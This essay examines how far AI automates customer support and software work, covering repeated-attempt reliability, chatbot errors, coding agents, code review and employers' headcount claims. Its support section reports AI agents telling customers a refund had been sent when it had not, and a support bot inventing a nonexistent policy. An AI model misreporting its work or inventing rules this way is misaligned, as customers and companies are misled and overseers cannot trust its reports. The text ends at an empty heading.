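A support centre gets the same kind of request again and again, so it matters whether an AI that succeeds once will succeed every time. Yao and colleagues tested this by repeating each task. GPT-4o passed 61 percent of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but it passed fewer than 25 percent on all eight attempts.

Two AI agents can have the same score on a single attempt but differ greatly in how much work a company can safely leave to them. Suppose a shop gets ten kinds of request. One agent always handles six kinds correctly and always fails the other four, while a second handles every kind correctly 60 percent of the time. Both score 60 percent on a single attempt. Over 20 attempts at each kind, the first agent still gets its six kinds right every time, while the second will almost certainly fail at least once on every kind. The shop can leave six kinds of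 request to the first agent and send the other four to representatives, but it can't safely leave any kind to the second.

Real models fall between these extremes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, including refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims, 20 times each.

| Model | Passed on one attempt | Passed on all 20 |
|---|---|---|
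| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 is 9 percentage points ahead of Kimi-K3 on one attempt but 30 points ahead on succeeding in all 20, so it is much closer than Kimi-K3 to the first agent in the example. A company would learn this only by repeating its tests. The one-attempt score still gives the average customer's chance of a correct result, since each customer gets one attempt. The score on all 20 shows how much of the work a company could hand over without expecting regular failures.

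About 80 percent of the failures began when a request to another system went wrong or found nothing and the AI did not recover. Sometimes it carried on as if the request had worked. In another 10 percent, the AI changed a record but left it in the wrong state, and sometimes it still reported success. In the kettle case, the AI might tell the customer that $45 was on its way when no money had been sent. The customer would probably say thank you, and the company would record a confirmed resolution.

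### Cases closed and work removed

AI mostly closes short cases, so it removes less work than its resolution rate suggests. Pylon's chief executive, Marty Kausas, argues this about support for business customers, where "easy questions" can be automated but take the least time. Data that a16z published gives his opinion some support. When AI passed a request straight to a representative, resolving it took 5.3 messages on average, compared with 3.9 at companies where people handled everything. The AI seems to have been sending people the harder cases.

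In this data, AI mostly sorted incoming messages. In two-thirds of cases at companies that used both AI and people, it read the request and sent it to a representative without writing anything to the customer. When it tried to help before handing over a case, representatives had about a third less work than when it handed over silently. About a third of what reached the AI was marketing, misdirected mail or automatic notifications rather than support requests. Filtering these out is useful, but saves a representative only a few seconds each time.

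A rough calculation suggests that AI can close some cases without reducing the number of messages in the cases left to representatives. Without AI, 100 business requests would take 390 messages. Suppose AI closes 15 of them and passes on the other 85, two-thirds silently at 5.3 messages per case and the rest at about 3.5. The representatives' cases then take about 400 messages, slightly more than before. This does not establish that AI saved no work, because companies without AI probably had a different mix of requests and messages are a poor measure of time. But a company that cut 15 percent of its staff because AI closed 15 percent of its cases could easily end up short-staffed.

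Both firms have an interest in concluding that AI assists representatives more than it replaces them, because Pylon sells software to support teams and a16z has invested in Pylon. Their data also comes mainly from support for businesses, where one customer can be worth a lot of money and questions vary widely. AI may take over a much larger share of the work at a shop that mostly answers questions about parcels.

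### When the answer is wrong

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what its chatbot said, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Other courts need not follow the decision, and the chatbot probably used older technology. Still, a company that lets AI answer customers should expect to have to honour the answers or compensate customers who relied on them.

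A mistake by the AI support agent at Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, spread much faster. In April 2025, a fault began logging users out when they switched between computers. One user wrote to customer support, and the AI agent, "Sam", replied that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription, though no such policy existed. Users shared the reply online and some cancelled their subscriptions before a co-founder, Michael Truell, apologised. The company said it would label AI replies to support emails from then on.

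Programmers who use Cursor can inspect the code it writes before they use it, but nobody at Cursor inspected this email. Skipping that check saves money on most support answers. But an invented policy can reach everyone who asks the same question or reads about it afterwards, so it can harm more people than the one customer usually assumed. A company can reduce this risk without checking every answer by having people review any reply that states a policy the AI cannot find in the company's documents.

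Some governments now require companies to keep a person available. Under European Union Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since June 2026, consumers buying financial services online can ask for a person if the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool. The right covers the period before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards. A Spanish law published in December 2025 covers more of the economy. It bars large companies, and suppliers of basic services such as electricity, from relying on automated customer service alone, and it gave them a year to adapt. AI can still close cases under such rules when customers accept it, but a company needs enough representatives for everyone who asks for one, however high its resolution rate.

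## From code completion to coding agents

An AI support agent can look up an order, issue a refund and tell the customer, all without human review. AI tools for programmers reached a comparable stage about a year later, in several steps that each left the programmer with less to do.

### Four ways to fix one fault

Suppose a shop's program ignores discount codes when it calculates refunds, so a customer who paid $36 for a $45 kettle gets $45 back. Somebody has to find the faulty code, correct it everywhere it appears, test the fix and submit it for review.

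With code completion, which Copilot offered from 2021, the programmer does nearly all of this. They find the function that calculates refunds, work out what is wrong and start typing the fix. The tool then suggests the rest of the line.

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the programmer could paste the function into a chat window and ask why refunds were too high. Copilot's version for large companies had a chat window inside the code editor that could also explain the company's existing code (Raymond and Dillon, 2026, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*). The programmer still had to put the answer in the right place and run the program. Quispe and Xu note that with the common tools of mid-2023, the programmer also had to supply any other files, test results or error messages the tools needed.

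The same mistake may also affect the confirmation email and the shop's accounts, whose code is in other files. In November 2024, code editors such as Cursor and Windsurf added modes that could change several files after one instruction. The programmer watches the edits appear, redirects the tool when it goes wrong and decides what to keep.

A coding agent can take on the whole repair. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes agents that have their own accounts on GitHub, so a programmer can assign one an issue (a written description of a fault or task) as they would a colleague. The agent searches the code for the refund calculation, edits the files and writes a test with a discounted order. It runs the tests, reads any error messages and tries again. Then it submits a pull request, a request for the team to add the change to the shared program. The programmer has to describe the fault well and then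 judge the finished change.

### What made agents workable

Within months of GPT-4's release in 2023, programmers tried to build agents through open-source projects such as AutoGPT and Aider, which gave chat models access to files and ran them in a loop. Quispe and Xu call this "delegation mechanics without delegation capability".

Two tests illustrate the gap between code completion and coding agents. In HumanEval, the standard test when Copilot was new, each task was to write one self-contained function. In SWE-bench, the AI receives a real issue from a GitHub project along with the project's code, and has to produce a change that resolves the issue. The best model in late 2023 resolved 2 percent of these issues. On a version of the test that people had checked for faulty tasks, the best scores were 33 percent in August 2024, 49 percent in October and above 70 percent in May 2025.

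Scores can rise this fast because a small improvement in each step makes a large difference over a long task. If one mistake spoils the result, raising the success rate per step from 99 to 99.9 percent lifts the chance of completing a 100-step task from about 37 to 90 percent.

Automatic tests help because they let the agent detect a failure and try again. If each attempt at the refund fault has a 50 percent chance of success and the tests catch every failure, the agent will succeed within three attempts 87.5 percent of the time. Real attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes, since an agent that misunderstands the fault may misunderstand it all three times.

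Agents also need tools. A support agent can't issue a refund until the company connects it to the order and payment systems. Programmers already did much of their work through text files and typed commands, which a language model can read and write. Even so, the Princeton team that built SWE-agent, an early agent from 2024, found it useful to design interfaces specifically for language models, which it described as "a new category of end users".

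The main coding agents came out between February and June 2025. GitHub added an agent mode to Copilot in February, Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May, and OpenAI and Google released their own agents in May and June. Claude Code signs the changes it helps to write, so Quispe and Xu could count the developers who first used it in public projects each quarter. The number rose from 1,557 in the first quarter of 2025 to 73,151 in the last. By February 2026, an estimated 22 to 29 percent of GitHub projects used agents, according to a survey of more than 120,000 projects cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026).

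### How much of the code AI writes

The highest figures come from companies that make AI. In April 2026, Google said that AI generated 75 percent of its new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024. Google also said that its developers review this code (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code*). Anthropic put its share above 90 percent, TechSpot reports.

Across the industry, AI's share of new code is lower and much less certain. A 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, put it at 47 percent, according to Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports another survey, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated an average of 42 percent for 2025, but this included code that AI had only "significantly assisted". The lowest figure, 27 percent, comes from an analysis of 4.2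 million developers between November 2025 and February 2026, which Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* (2026) describes as a direct measurement. AI therefore probably writes between a quarter and a half of new code across the industry, and nearly all of it at some AI companies.

Some companies also set targets for the share of code written with AI. Meta expected 65 percent of the engineers in some teams to write more than three-quarters of their code with AI in the first half of 2026, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Such targets give engineers a reason to use AI even for changes they could make faster by hand.

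AI can write a high share of a team's code without people writing less. If a team still writes 1,000 lines a week by hand and AI adds 3,000, AI's share is 75 percent.

At one company, though, people clearly wrote less code themselves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent by April 2026. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later, and only about 31 of those were not labelled as AI-written.

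### Who makes the decisions

When AI writes most of the code, the programmer's job depends on which decisions the AI also makes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session and listed the decisions in it. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

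A typical session had about four exchanges, and each instruction led to around ten actions by the agent. Experts in the subject prompted about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if it achieved what the person wanted and left firm evidence, such as passed tests. Novices had verified successes in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people with at least intermediate knowledge.

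People did better when they understood the problem, which could be in accounting or law, and they did not need to know how to program. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. This suggests that being unable to write code is now a low barrier to the kinds of software work people bring to Claude Code. But a lawyer who chooses to use a coding agent is probably more technical than most lawyers. Anthropic also inferred people's occupations from their sessions and could not tell whether anybody later used the code.

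Quispe and Xu's study of developers on GitHub also suggests that agents help people do work outside their training. Developers began working in more programming languages when they adopted Claude Code, and those who had previously used few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with broader experience. About two-thirds of the increase in languages remained when Quispe and Xu excluded every change that Claude had helped write. Developers must therefore have written some of the code in unfamiliar languages themselves, unless they also used AI tools that leave no signature.

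In their model, delegation has no value to a person who cannot specify the work and check the result. The Claude Code sessions fit this quite well, since people did most of the planning themselves and novices succeeded about half as often as everyone else.

### What counts as automation in Anthropic's data

For its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorts uses of its Claude models into automation and augmentation. In automation, a person gives an instruction and takes the result, or mainly reports errors so the AI can try again. In augmentation, the person works on the task with the AI, has it check their work, or uses it to learn.

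This differs from whether the AI handles a task end to end or assists a person. If a programmer asks for a fix in one sentence and then reads every line of it, the request counts as automation, but the AI is still assisting because the programmer decides whether to use the result.

Coding has been moving from Claude's chat website to the API, which other programs, including Claude Code, use to send requests to the model. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18 percent on the website and rose by 14 percent in the API. Customer service tasks, such as automated help with payments and billing, are also common in the API. API requests are much more likely than website requests to be plain instructions with no person involved in the exchange. Both occupations therefore appear where companies build automatic systems, although the data does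 not show how often people check the output.

In February 2026, automation's share of API traffic fell sharply. The drop may reflect a change in the mix of requests more than companies taking work back from AI. Claude Code had come to account for a large share of the traffic, and it breaks one job into many small requests that Anthropic labels separately.

A later edition of the index gives a clearer sign that people delegate more to agents. Anthropic rated how much the AI decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the work on the same tasks. For example, the median chat took 13 rounds of conversation to produce a blog post, while the median Claude Code session took one instruction.

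Claude's users are also a poor sample of the economy. About 30 percent of respondents to Anthropic's survey worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers. A few large customers can affect the data too. If a company like Intercom moved its support agent to another supplier's model, customer service would shrink in Anthropic's figures without any change in how support centres work.

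### More code, but little more finished software

The most detailed evidence on what companies gain comes from Chen and Stratton, who studied about 300 million work events at 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. They used data from Jellyfish, whose software lets managers follow their engineering teams' work. The data covers code changes, calendars, AI tool use and records from Jira, a program teams use to list tasks and mark them finished.

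Companies adopted the tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at companies that had just adopted them with changes over the same months at companies that had not. For example, if commits rise by 25 percent at the adopters and by 5 percent elsewhere, the method attributes the 20-point difference to AI. (A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together. A pull request usually contains several.)

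| Change after adoption | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% (could be chance) | 30% |
| Commits | 9% | 20% |
| Pull requests | 5% (could be chance) | 23% |
| Finished tasks | No clear change | No clear change; more than 12% ruled out |

To check whether bigger tasks were hiding a gain in output, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each task. The average prediction did not change, but reviews took longer and led to more comments and corrections. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news report on what appears to be the same study, says that review times rose by 49 percent and that requests for revisions nearly doubled.

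The method assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same path as other companies. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks and legal approval delay adoption by different amounts for reasons largely unrelated to a company's growth. But Raymond and Dillon found that early adopters of Copilot were already hiring more people before its launch. If adopters were growing faster anyway, the true effect on output could be even smaller than the estimate.

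In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found much larger gains in code, but those gains similarly shrank on the way to a finished product. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted each tool with similarly active developers a year earlier. With completion and both kinds of agent (those that work alongside the developer and those that work alone), developers made 2.8 times as many commits and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but published only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users install.

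These gains are for individuals who chose to use the tools, whereas Chen and Stratton's are averages across whole companies, including developers who hardly used them. That probably explains much of the difference in effect size.

Demirer and colleagues summarise the lost gains in one number, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. It measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other. If the two have equal weight and both start at 1, output is:

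(½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human work^(−3))^(−1/3)

With equal weights, chosen for illustration, doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. In this model, a better code-writing tool adds very little once code is plentiful, and a company gains far more by making review and release faster.

Producing more software may not increase its use either. New apps increased in most of the four large app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. If the same were true of software in general, demand would not grow enough to offset the labour that agents save. However, these marketplaces leave out most of the software that companies buy for their own operations or build for themselves, which many developers work on.

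Chen and Stratton found no clear effect of agents on employment. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in a company's total staff and of more than 13.8 percent in its number of engineers. The second limit is loose enough that a company with 200 engineers could have lost 27 of them without contradicting the result.

Even a tighter bound on the change in headcount could miss a change in hiring. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot cut technical hiring by 29 percent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39, at companies that adopted it because a scheduled contract review came up. These companies had about 8,000 employees on average, so headcount barely changed in the first year.

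### When reviewers cannot keep up

In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said he had submitted 27 pull requests in one day and 22 the next, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026). A colleague who spent a full eight hours reviewing the first day's changes would have had less than 18 minutes for each.

A study by He and colleagues followed a company whose technology chief asked developers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they completed per person within twelve months. They reached that target in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer first used AI, and reached about 1.5 times the earlier level as they gained experience. The gain was 44 percent in projects started since 2022 and an uncertain 12 percent in older ones. The older projects may be more like the mature ones in METR's trial, where experienced programmers worked more slowly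 with AI.

The number of people who reviewed code grew by only half, so each had about twice as many changes to handle. The table's numbers are approximate because they combine He and colleagues' figures for the number of pull requests and the share that people reviewed.

| For every 100 pull requests at the start | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A colleague reviewed it and wrote comments | 39 | 65 |
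| A colleague approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No colleague reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but most of the extra approvals included no comments, and nine times as many changes went through without a colleague's review. AI made up for the missing human review, as the share of changes it reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent. Late in the study, the company began to let some changes through with only AI's approval.

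Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that only undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a fix soon after an AI-written change. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss faults that take months to appear and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company gave developers unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, so other companies should expect smaller gains.

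AI review is common elsewhere too. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47 percent said their organisations had agents review code that the same agents had written. Still, 45 percent said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI's changes as thoroughly as human ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in finding that review was a problem.

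### Has software caught up with support?

Coding agents now do far more work than support agents before a person looks at the result. A support case may take a few steps, whereas a coding agent can work for hours, change many files and fix its own mistakes.

In software, less work still seems to take effect without any human check than in customer support, although the difference may be smaller than most people assume. At the company that He and colleagues studied, no colleague reviewed about 32 percent of changes in April 2026, up from 11 percent before AI wrote much of the code. In the Pylon data, AI closed 15 percent of all support requests at companies that serve businesses and 35 percent at those that serve consumers. But the developer who instructed the agent may have read the change before submitting it, so the share of changes that nobody read is lower than 32 percent, perhaps much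 lower. The 32 percent also comes from a single company that is unusually enthusiastic about AI.

The trend in review is the opposite in public GitHub projects, where *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were reviewed less often than people's but that the gap was closing. Some of these projects may have no second person to review anything, so they are a poor guide to what companies do.

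In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. Eleven months later, AI can write most of the code, but companies still rely heavily on people to plan the work and approve the result. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to ease these bottlenecks.

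AI reviewers could make human review unnecessary for many changes. In the earlier illustration, 5 percent of code changes are wrong, a mistake costs $5,000, and a $60 human review catches 80 percent of mistakes. If tests catch 60 percent of the faulty changes and an AI reviewer catches half of the rest, 1 percent of all changes are still wrong. Human review then prevents an average of only $40 in losses per change, less than it costs, so the company should drop it. But if the AI reviewer overlooks the same things as the AI that wrote the code and catches only a tenth of the faulty changes that pass the tests, human review prevents $72 and is still worth paying for.

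Companies also review code for reasons not included in this calculation. Raymond and Dillon note that large organisations must control who can change their live systems and keep a record of every change. Reviewers also learn how the program works, which helps when something breaks.

Above all, code review keeps one mistake from affecting many customers. An AI support agent that overlooks a discount code when refunding a kettle usually overpays one person. If a coding agent puts the same mistake into the refund program, the shop overpays every refunded customer who used a discount code until somebody notices.

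## What employers say AI has done to their headcount

A company can count the cases its AI closes or the lines of code it writes without knowing how many fewer people it needs. Several employers have still given figures for AI's effect on jobs. Two of the best known come from customer support, though both need qualification. Klarna said in 2024 that its AI did the work of 700 people, and Salesforce said in 2025 that it had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.

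### Klarna's 700 representatives

In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, introduced an AI assistant built with OpenAI. The assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, and Fortune (2024) reported that it was handling two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. The average conversation took two minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent. Klarna said the assistant did as much work as 700 full-time representatives and would add $40 million to that year's profit.

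None of those representatives worked for Klarna. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* (2024) that the company bought its customer service from outside suppliers. Klarna had laid off about 800 of its own employees in 2022, after investors became more cautious, but none of them worked in customer service. Siemiatkowski complained that people had confused the two events.

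The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for its suppliers and what it now expected to pay them, or about $57,000 for each of the 700 representatives. It is less clear whether Klarna had subtracted the cost of the AI. A gain in profit should be net of that cost, but Siemiatkowski mentioned only the suppliers in his explanation.

In the same interview, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna used to need 3,000 representatives on average and now needed "a little more than 2,000". That is a fall of nearly 1,000, or roughly a third, whereas a fall of 700 would be 23 percent. Both percentages are much smaller than the 67 percent of chats that the assistant took on.

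A rough calculation helps explain the gap. If a full-time representative works 160 hours a month, 700 representatives work 112,000 hours, which is just under three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. But Klarna said the average conversation used to take 11 minutes. At that length, handling the same conversations one at a time would have taken about 2,600 representatives. Representatives probably handled several chats at once, and the AI probably got the shorter ones.

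It may also have passed many customers on to human staff. Gergely Orosz, who writes about software engineering, tested the assistant in 2024 and found that it recited the company's documents accurately, then quickly sent him to a person. He wrote that it "acts basically as a filter to get to customer support" (quoted in Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). A chat the AI handles this way may not count as resolved, even by the loose definitions many suppliers use. The figure of 700 is therefore easier to believe than a larger one based on the number of chats would have been.

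### Klarna's return to human representatives

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was hiring people so that customers could always reach a person. He said the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". Many people took this as an admission that replacing representatives with AI had failed.

However, the recruitment drive had brought in only two freelance representatives, according to Ivanova. They were part of a pilot in which people chose their own hours, worked from anywhere in Sweden and earned at least 400 kronor (about $41) an hour. A spokesperson said Klarna was still not replacing employees who left and was "very much still AI-first".

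More than a year after Klarna introduced its AI assistant, thousands of people were still answering its customers. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped the pilot would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" employed by Klarna's suppliers. Klarna had never handed the whole operation to AI, so it had much less to reverse than the headlines implied. It planned to change who did the human part of the work, and Siemiatkowski said nothing about giving the AI's part back to people.

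In June 2025 he said that Klarna had made the change because it needed different kinds of workers for more complex requests and had realised that "there will be a higher value to human connection" (Fortune, 2025, quoting an interview with the Times). This fits the prediction that when AI takes the easy cases, the people who remain need more skill and can earn more, but two freelancers are very weak evidence for it.

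Meanwhile, Klarna said its AI was doing more work. On an earnings call in November 2025, Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of more than 853 full-time representatives and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025). The same report quotes Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, who thought Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI. These views can both be true, because a company can give AI too many of its cases, hire a few people to fix the resulting problems, and still have AI handle more cases every month as it gains customers.

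### What Klarna's accounts add

Klarna (2026) reported that customer service and operations cost $58 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from $51 million a year earlier. If AI were still steadily replacing representatives, one would expect these costs to fall, or at least to fall per customer. They did fall relative to revenue, from about 6.2 to 5.6 percent, because revenue grew by 27 percent. But revenue also grows when customers spend more or Klarna earns more from each purchase, which doesn't necessarily create more support cases.

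Klarna's active customers grew by only 8 percent, to 120 million. The cost of customer service and operations therefore rose from about 46 cents per customer in the second quarter of 2025 to 48 cents a year later. The cost per $1,000 of purchases fell slightly, from about $1.64 to $1.58. Klarna seems to have kept these costs roughly in line with the size of its business, which is much less impressive than the headline numbers.

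AI may still have saved a lot of money. If the $60 million is an annual saving, or $15 million a quarter, the quarter's costs might have been $73 million without AI. We cannot confirm this from the accounts, because the category also includes operations other than customer service, and exchange rates affect the total.

Klarna also still depends on outside companies for customer service. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes these providers as "strategic for Klarna's operations". Klarna reviews performance with their managers every week, visits each site at least once a year and surveys the representatives anonymously. The company used a temporary exemption in European reporting rules to leave out fuller disclosures about suppliers' workers, so outsiders can't easily compare the 853 full-time equivalents claimed for the AI with the number of people still doing the work.

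### Klarna's own employees

Klarna's own workforce also shrank, and many accounts treat this as part of the same story. The table separates the two groups.

| Date | Outsourced representatives | Klarna's employees |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Need falls from 3,000 to a little over 2,000 | About 4,000 |
| August 2024 | | 3,800 |
| May 2025 | "A few thousand" | |
| November 2025 | AI does the work of 853 | |
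| February 2026 | | Under 3,000 |

The size of the fall in Klarna's headcount depends on the starting date. HRreview's *AI halved Klarna workforce without layoffs, says chief* gives a fall from 7,400 employees to about 3,000, while Hogg (2024), in *Klarna has 1,800 employees it hopes AI will render obsolete*, gives a peak of 5,000. Klarna reported that headcount had fallen by 49 percent since the last quarter of 2022. If that left fewer than 3,000 people, Klarna started with fewer than 5,900. The figure of 7,400 probably dates from before the 2022 layoffs, which Siemiatkowski himself says had nothing to do with AI, so counting from it would wrongly attribute those cuts to AI.

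Klarna stopped recruiting in October 2023 and let the workforce shrink as people left. *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) reports that about 20 percent of employees leave each year. At that rate, a workforce of 4,000 in early 2024 would fall to 2,560 after two years without hiring. Ordinary turnover is therefore more than enough to explain the actual fall to just under 3,000.

Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, again without layoffs. At the same turnover, a complete hiring freeze would shrink the workforce to that number in two years and to about 1,230 in four. Klarna could therefore fill around half of its vacancies and still meet the forecast.

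We can't tell from a hiring freeze alone why an employer needs fewer people. Hogg suggests that Klarna may have overstated AI's contribution, because interest rates were falling and many technology companies were cutting staff after hiring too many during the pandemic. Klarna was also preparing to sell shares to the public after its value had fallen from $40 billion to $6.7 billion, and investors would have liked to hear that it could do more with fewer people.

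Revenue per employee, a popular measure, is misleading when support work is outsourced. Klarna reported $1.24 million per employee, 3.6 times as much as in 2022. But Klarna said its AI was doing the work of outsourced representatives, who are not employees, so replacing 700 of them does not change the figure.

When Siemiatkowski announced a hiring freeze in 2023 at Klarna, the company best known for giving support work to AI, he made an exception for engineers. One would expect this if AI could close support cases but only assist with code. In December 2024 Klarna said it had hired nobody for a year, so the exception does not seem to have lasted.

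Munis reports that Klarna had raised the pay of the employees who stayed by nearly 50 percent, partly to give them some security if AI later took their jobs. Siemiatkowski did not mention a similar arrangement for the suppliers' representatives, who had lost their work first.

### Salesforce's 4,000 positions

Salesforce had its own support staff, so its numbers should have been easier to interpret. In late summer 2025, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had gone from 9,000 support staff to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people. AI was handling about half of its conversations with customers. The reduction of about 4,000 positions, or about 44 percent, is one of the largest in support staff that any employer has attributed to AI.

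Salesforce's later account of the same change leaves out both totals. The company deployed Agentforce, its own AI agent, on its help website in early 2025. Within a few months, the agent had handled 2.6 million conversations with a resolution rate of 63 percent. Over the following year, Salesforce moved "hundreds" of support engineers to growing parts of the business and did not replace some others who left. One engineer joined a team that helps customers use the product, and another began working on contract renewals.

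These statements are hard to reconcile. "Hundreds" presumably means that fewer than 1,000 people moved to other work, so more than 3,000 of the 4,000 positions must have gone in some other way. If 20 percent of support staff leave each year, about 1,200 of the 9,000 would have left in the roughly eight months between early 2025 and Benioff's statement. Even if another 1,000 moved to other work, about 1,800 of the lost positions would remain unexplained.

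Much higher turnover could explain the gap. The industry estimates turnover in contact centres at 60 percent a year. At that rate, about 3,000 people would have left in eight months, which is nearly enough to explain it. But Salesforce's support engineers probably leave less often, because they are technical specialists with better prospects than most frontline representatives. Two of those the company describes had worked in support for seven years and more than eight years, though it chose whom to describe, so they may have stayed longer than most. Benioff may also have included contractors in the 9,000, or compared numbers from dates more than eight months apart. Or Salesforce may have dismissed more people than its later account implies.

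The amount of work does not quite match either. If AI takes half of all conversations and resolves 63 percent of those, it closes about 32 percent of the total. If those conversations were as long as the rest, the company could do without 32 percent of its support staff, or roughly 2,800 people. But AI usually closes the shorter ones, so the saving would be smaller. Some of the 2.6 million conversations may also have come from customers who would otherwise have searched the help pages instead of contacting a person. Such conversations raise AI's share without saving any work.

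Salesforce sells Agentforce to other companies, so both versions serve as advertising. The fall in headcount from 9,000 to 5,000 will impress companies that want lower support costs, while those worried about how their staff will react will prefer to hear that engineers were redeployed and their new managers were pleased with them. Klarna does not sell support software, but it also wanted to impress investors.

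I think Salesforce probably did remove many support positions and that AI was an important reason. If so, this was whole-job automation for those positions, even if the people who held them kept a job. But it affected less than half of the department, and about 5,000 people remained.

### When the work turns out not to have gone

Commonwealth Bank of Australia is the clearest example of an employer that cut jobs because of AI and then found it still needed the people. In July 2025, the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service positions after introducing an AI system to answer phone calls, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank reversed the decision, apologised and admitted that the positions had not been redundant.

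The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week should have raised doubts about whether those calls were the work of 45 people. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take 333 hours, or about nine people's working week. Allowing for breaks and time between calls, they might take a dozen people. Calls would have to average about 50 minutes to keep 45 people busy.

Commonwealth Bank discovered its mistake quickly because unanswered calls form a queue, and because it had a union willing to challenge it. Customers of a company with neither a visible queue nor a union might wait longer or give up. In July 2026, Uber cut jobs too. As with the bank, the announcement shows what the employer has decided, but it takes longer to find out whether the remaining staff can manage.

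### Block, Snap and Intuit

Software companies made their largest cuts later, and they dismissed employees outright. Block, which runs the payment services Square and Cash App, announced in February 2026 that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. Its co-founder Jack Dorsey said AI tools allowed much smaller teams to do the work. Snap and Intuit also made cuts in 2026, and in all three cases people disagreed about whether AI was the real cause.

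Sceptics had a good argument that Block may have been able to dismiss thousands of people without any help from AI. The company had more than tripled its staff in three years, from fewer than 4,000 at the end of 2019 to more than 12,000 at the end of 2022. Even after the cut, it was still well above its pre-pandemic size.

The measured effects of AI on software engineering do not support Block's cut of about 40 percent of its staff either. Even the largest gain from coding agents consistent with Chen and Stratton's data, 12 percent more finished tasks, would justify cutting only 11 percent of engineers.

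That comparison is not entirely fair to Dorsey. Chen and Stratton's data ends in March 2026 and averages over hundreds of companies, some of which hardly used the tools. Block may have gained far more than most, and many of the people it dismissed were not engineers. Dorsey may also have been anticipating what AI would soon be able to do. If so, Block cut the jobs because of a forecast that nobody could yet verify.

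Claims about software jobs are also harder to check than claims about support jobs. Anyone can estimate whether 2,000 phone calls amount to 45 jobs, or whether 2.3 million chats amount to 700. Software work has no comparable unit, so an outsider does not know what to count when a company says that AI does the work of 1,000 developers. Lines of code are a poor measure because agents produce so many of them. An employer can therefore attribute almost any number of software layoffs to AI with little risk of being contradicted.

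### What managers say in surveys

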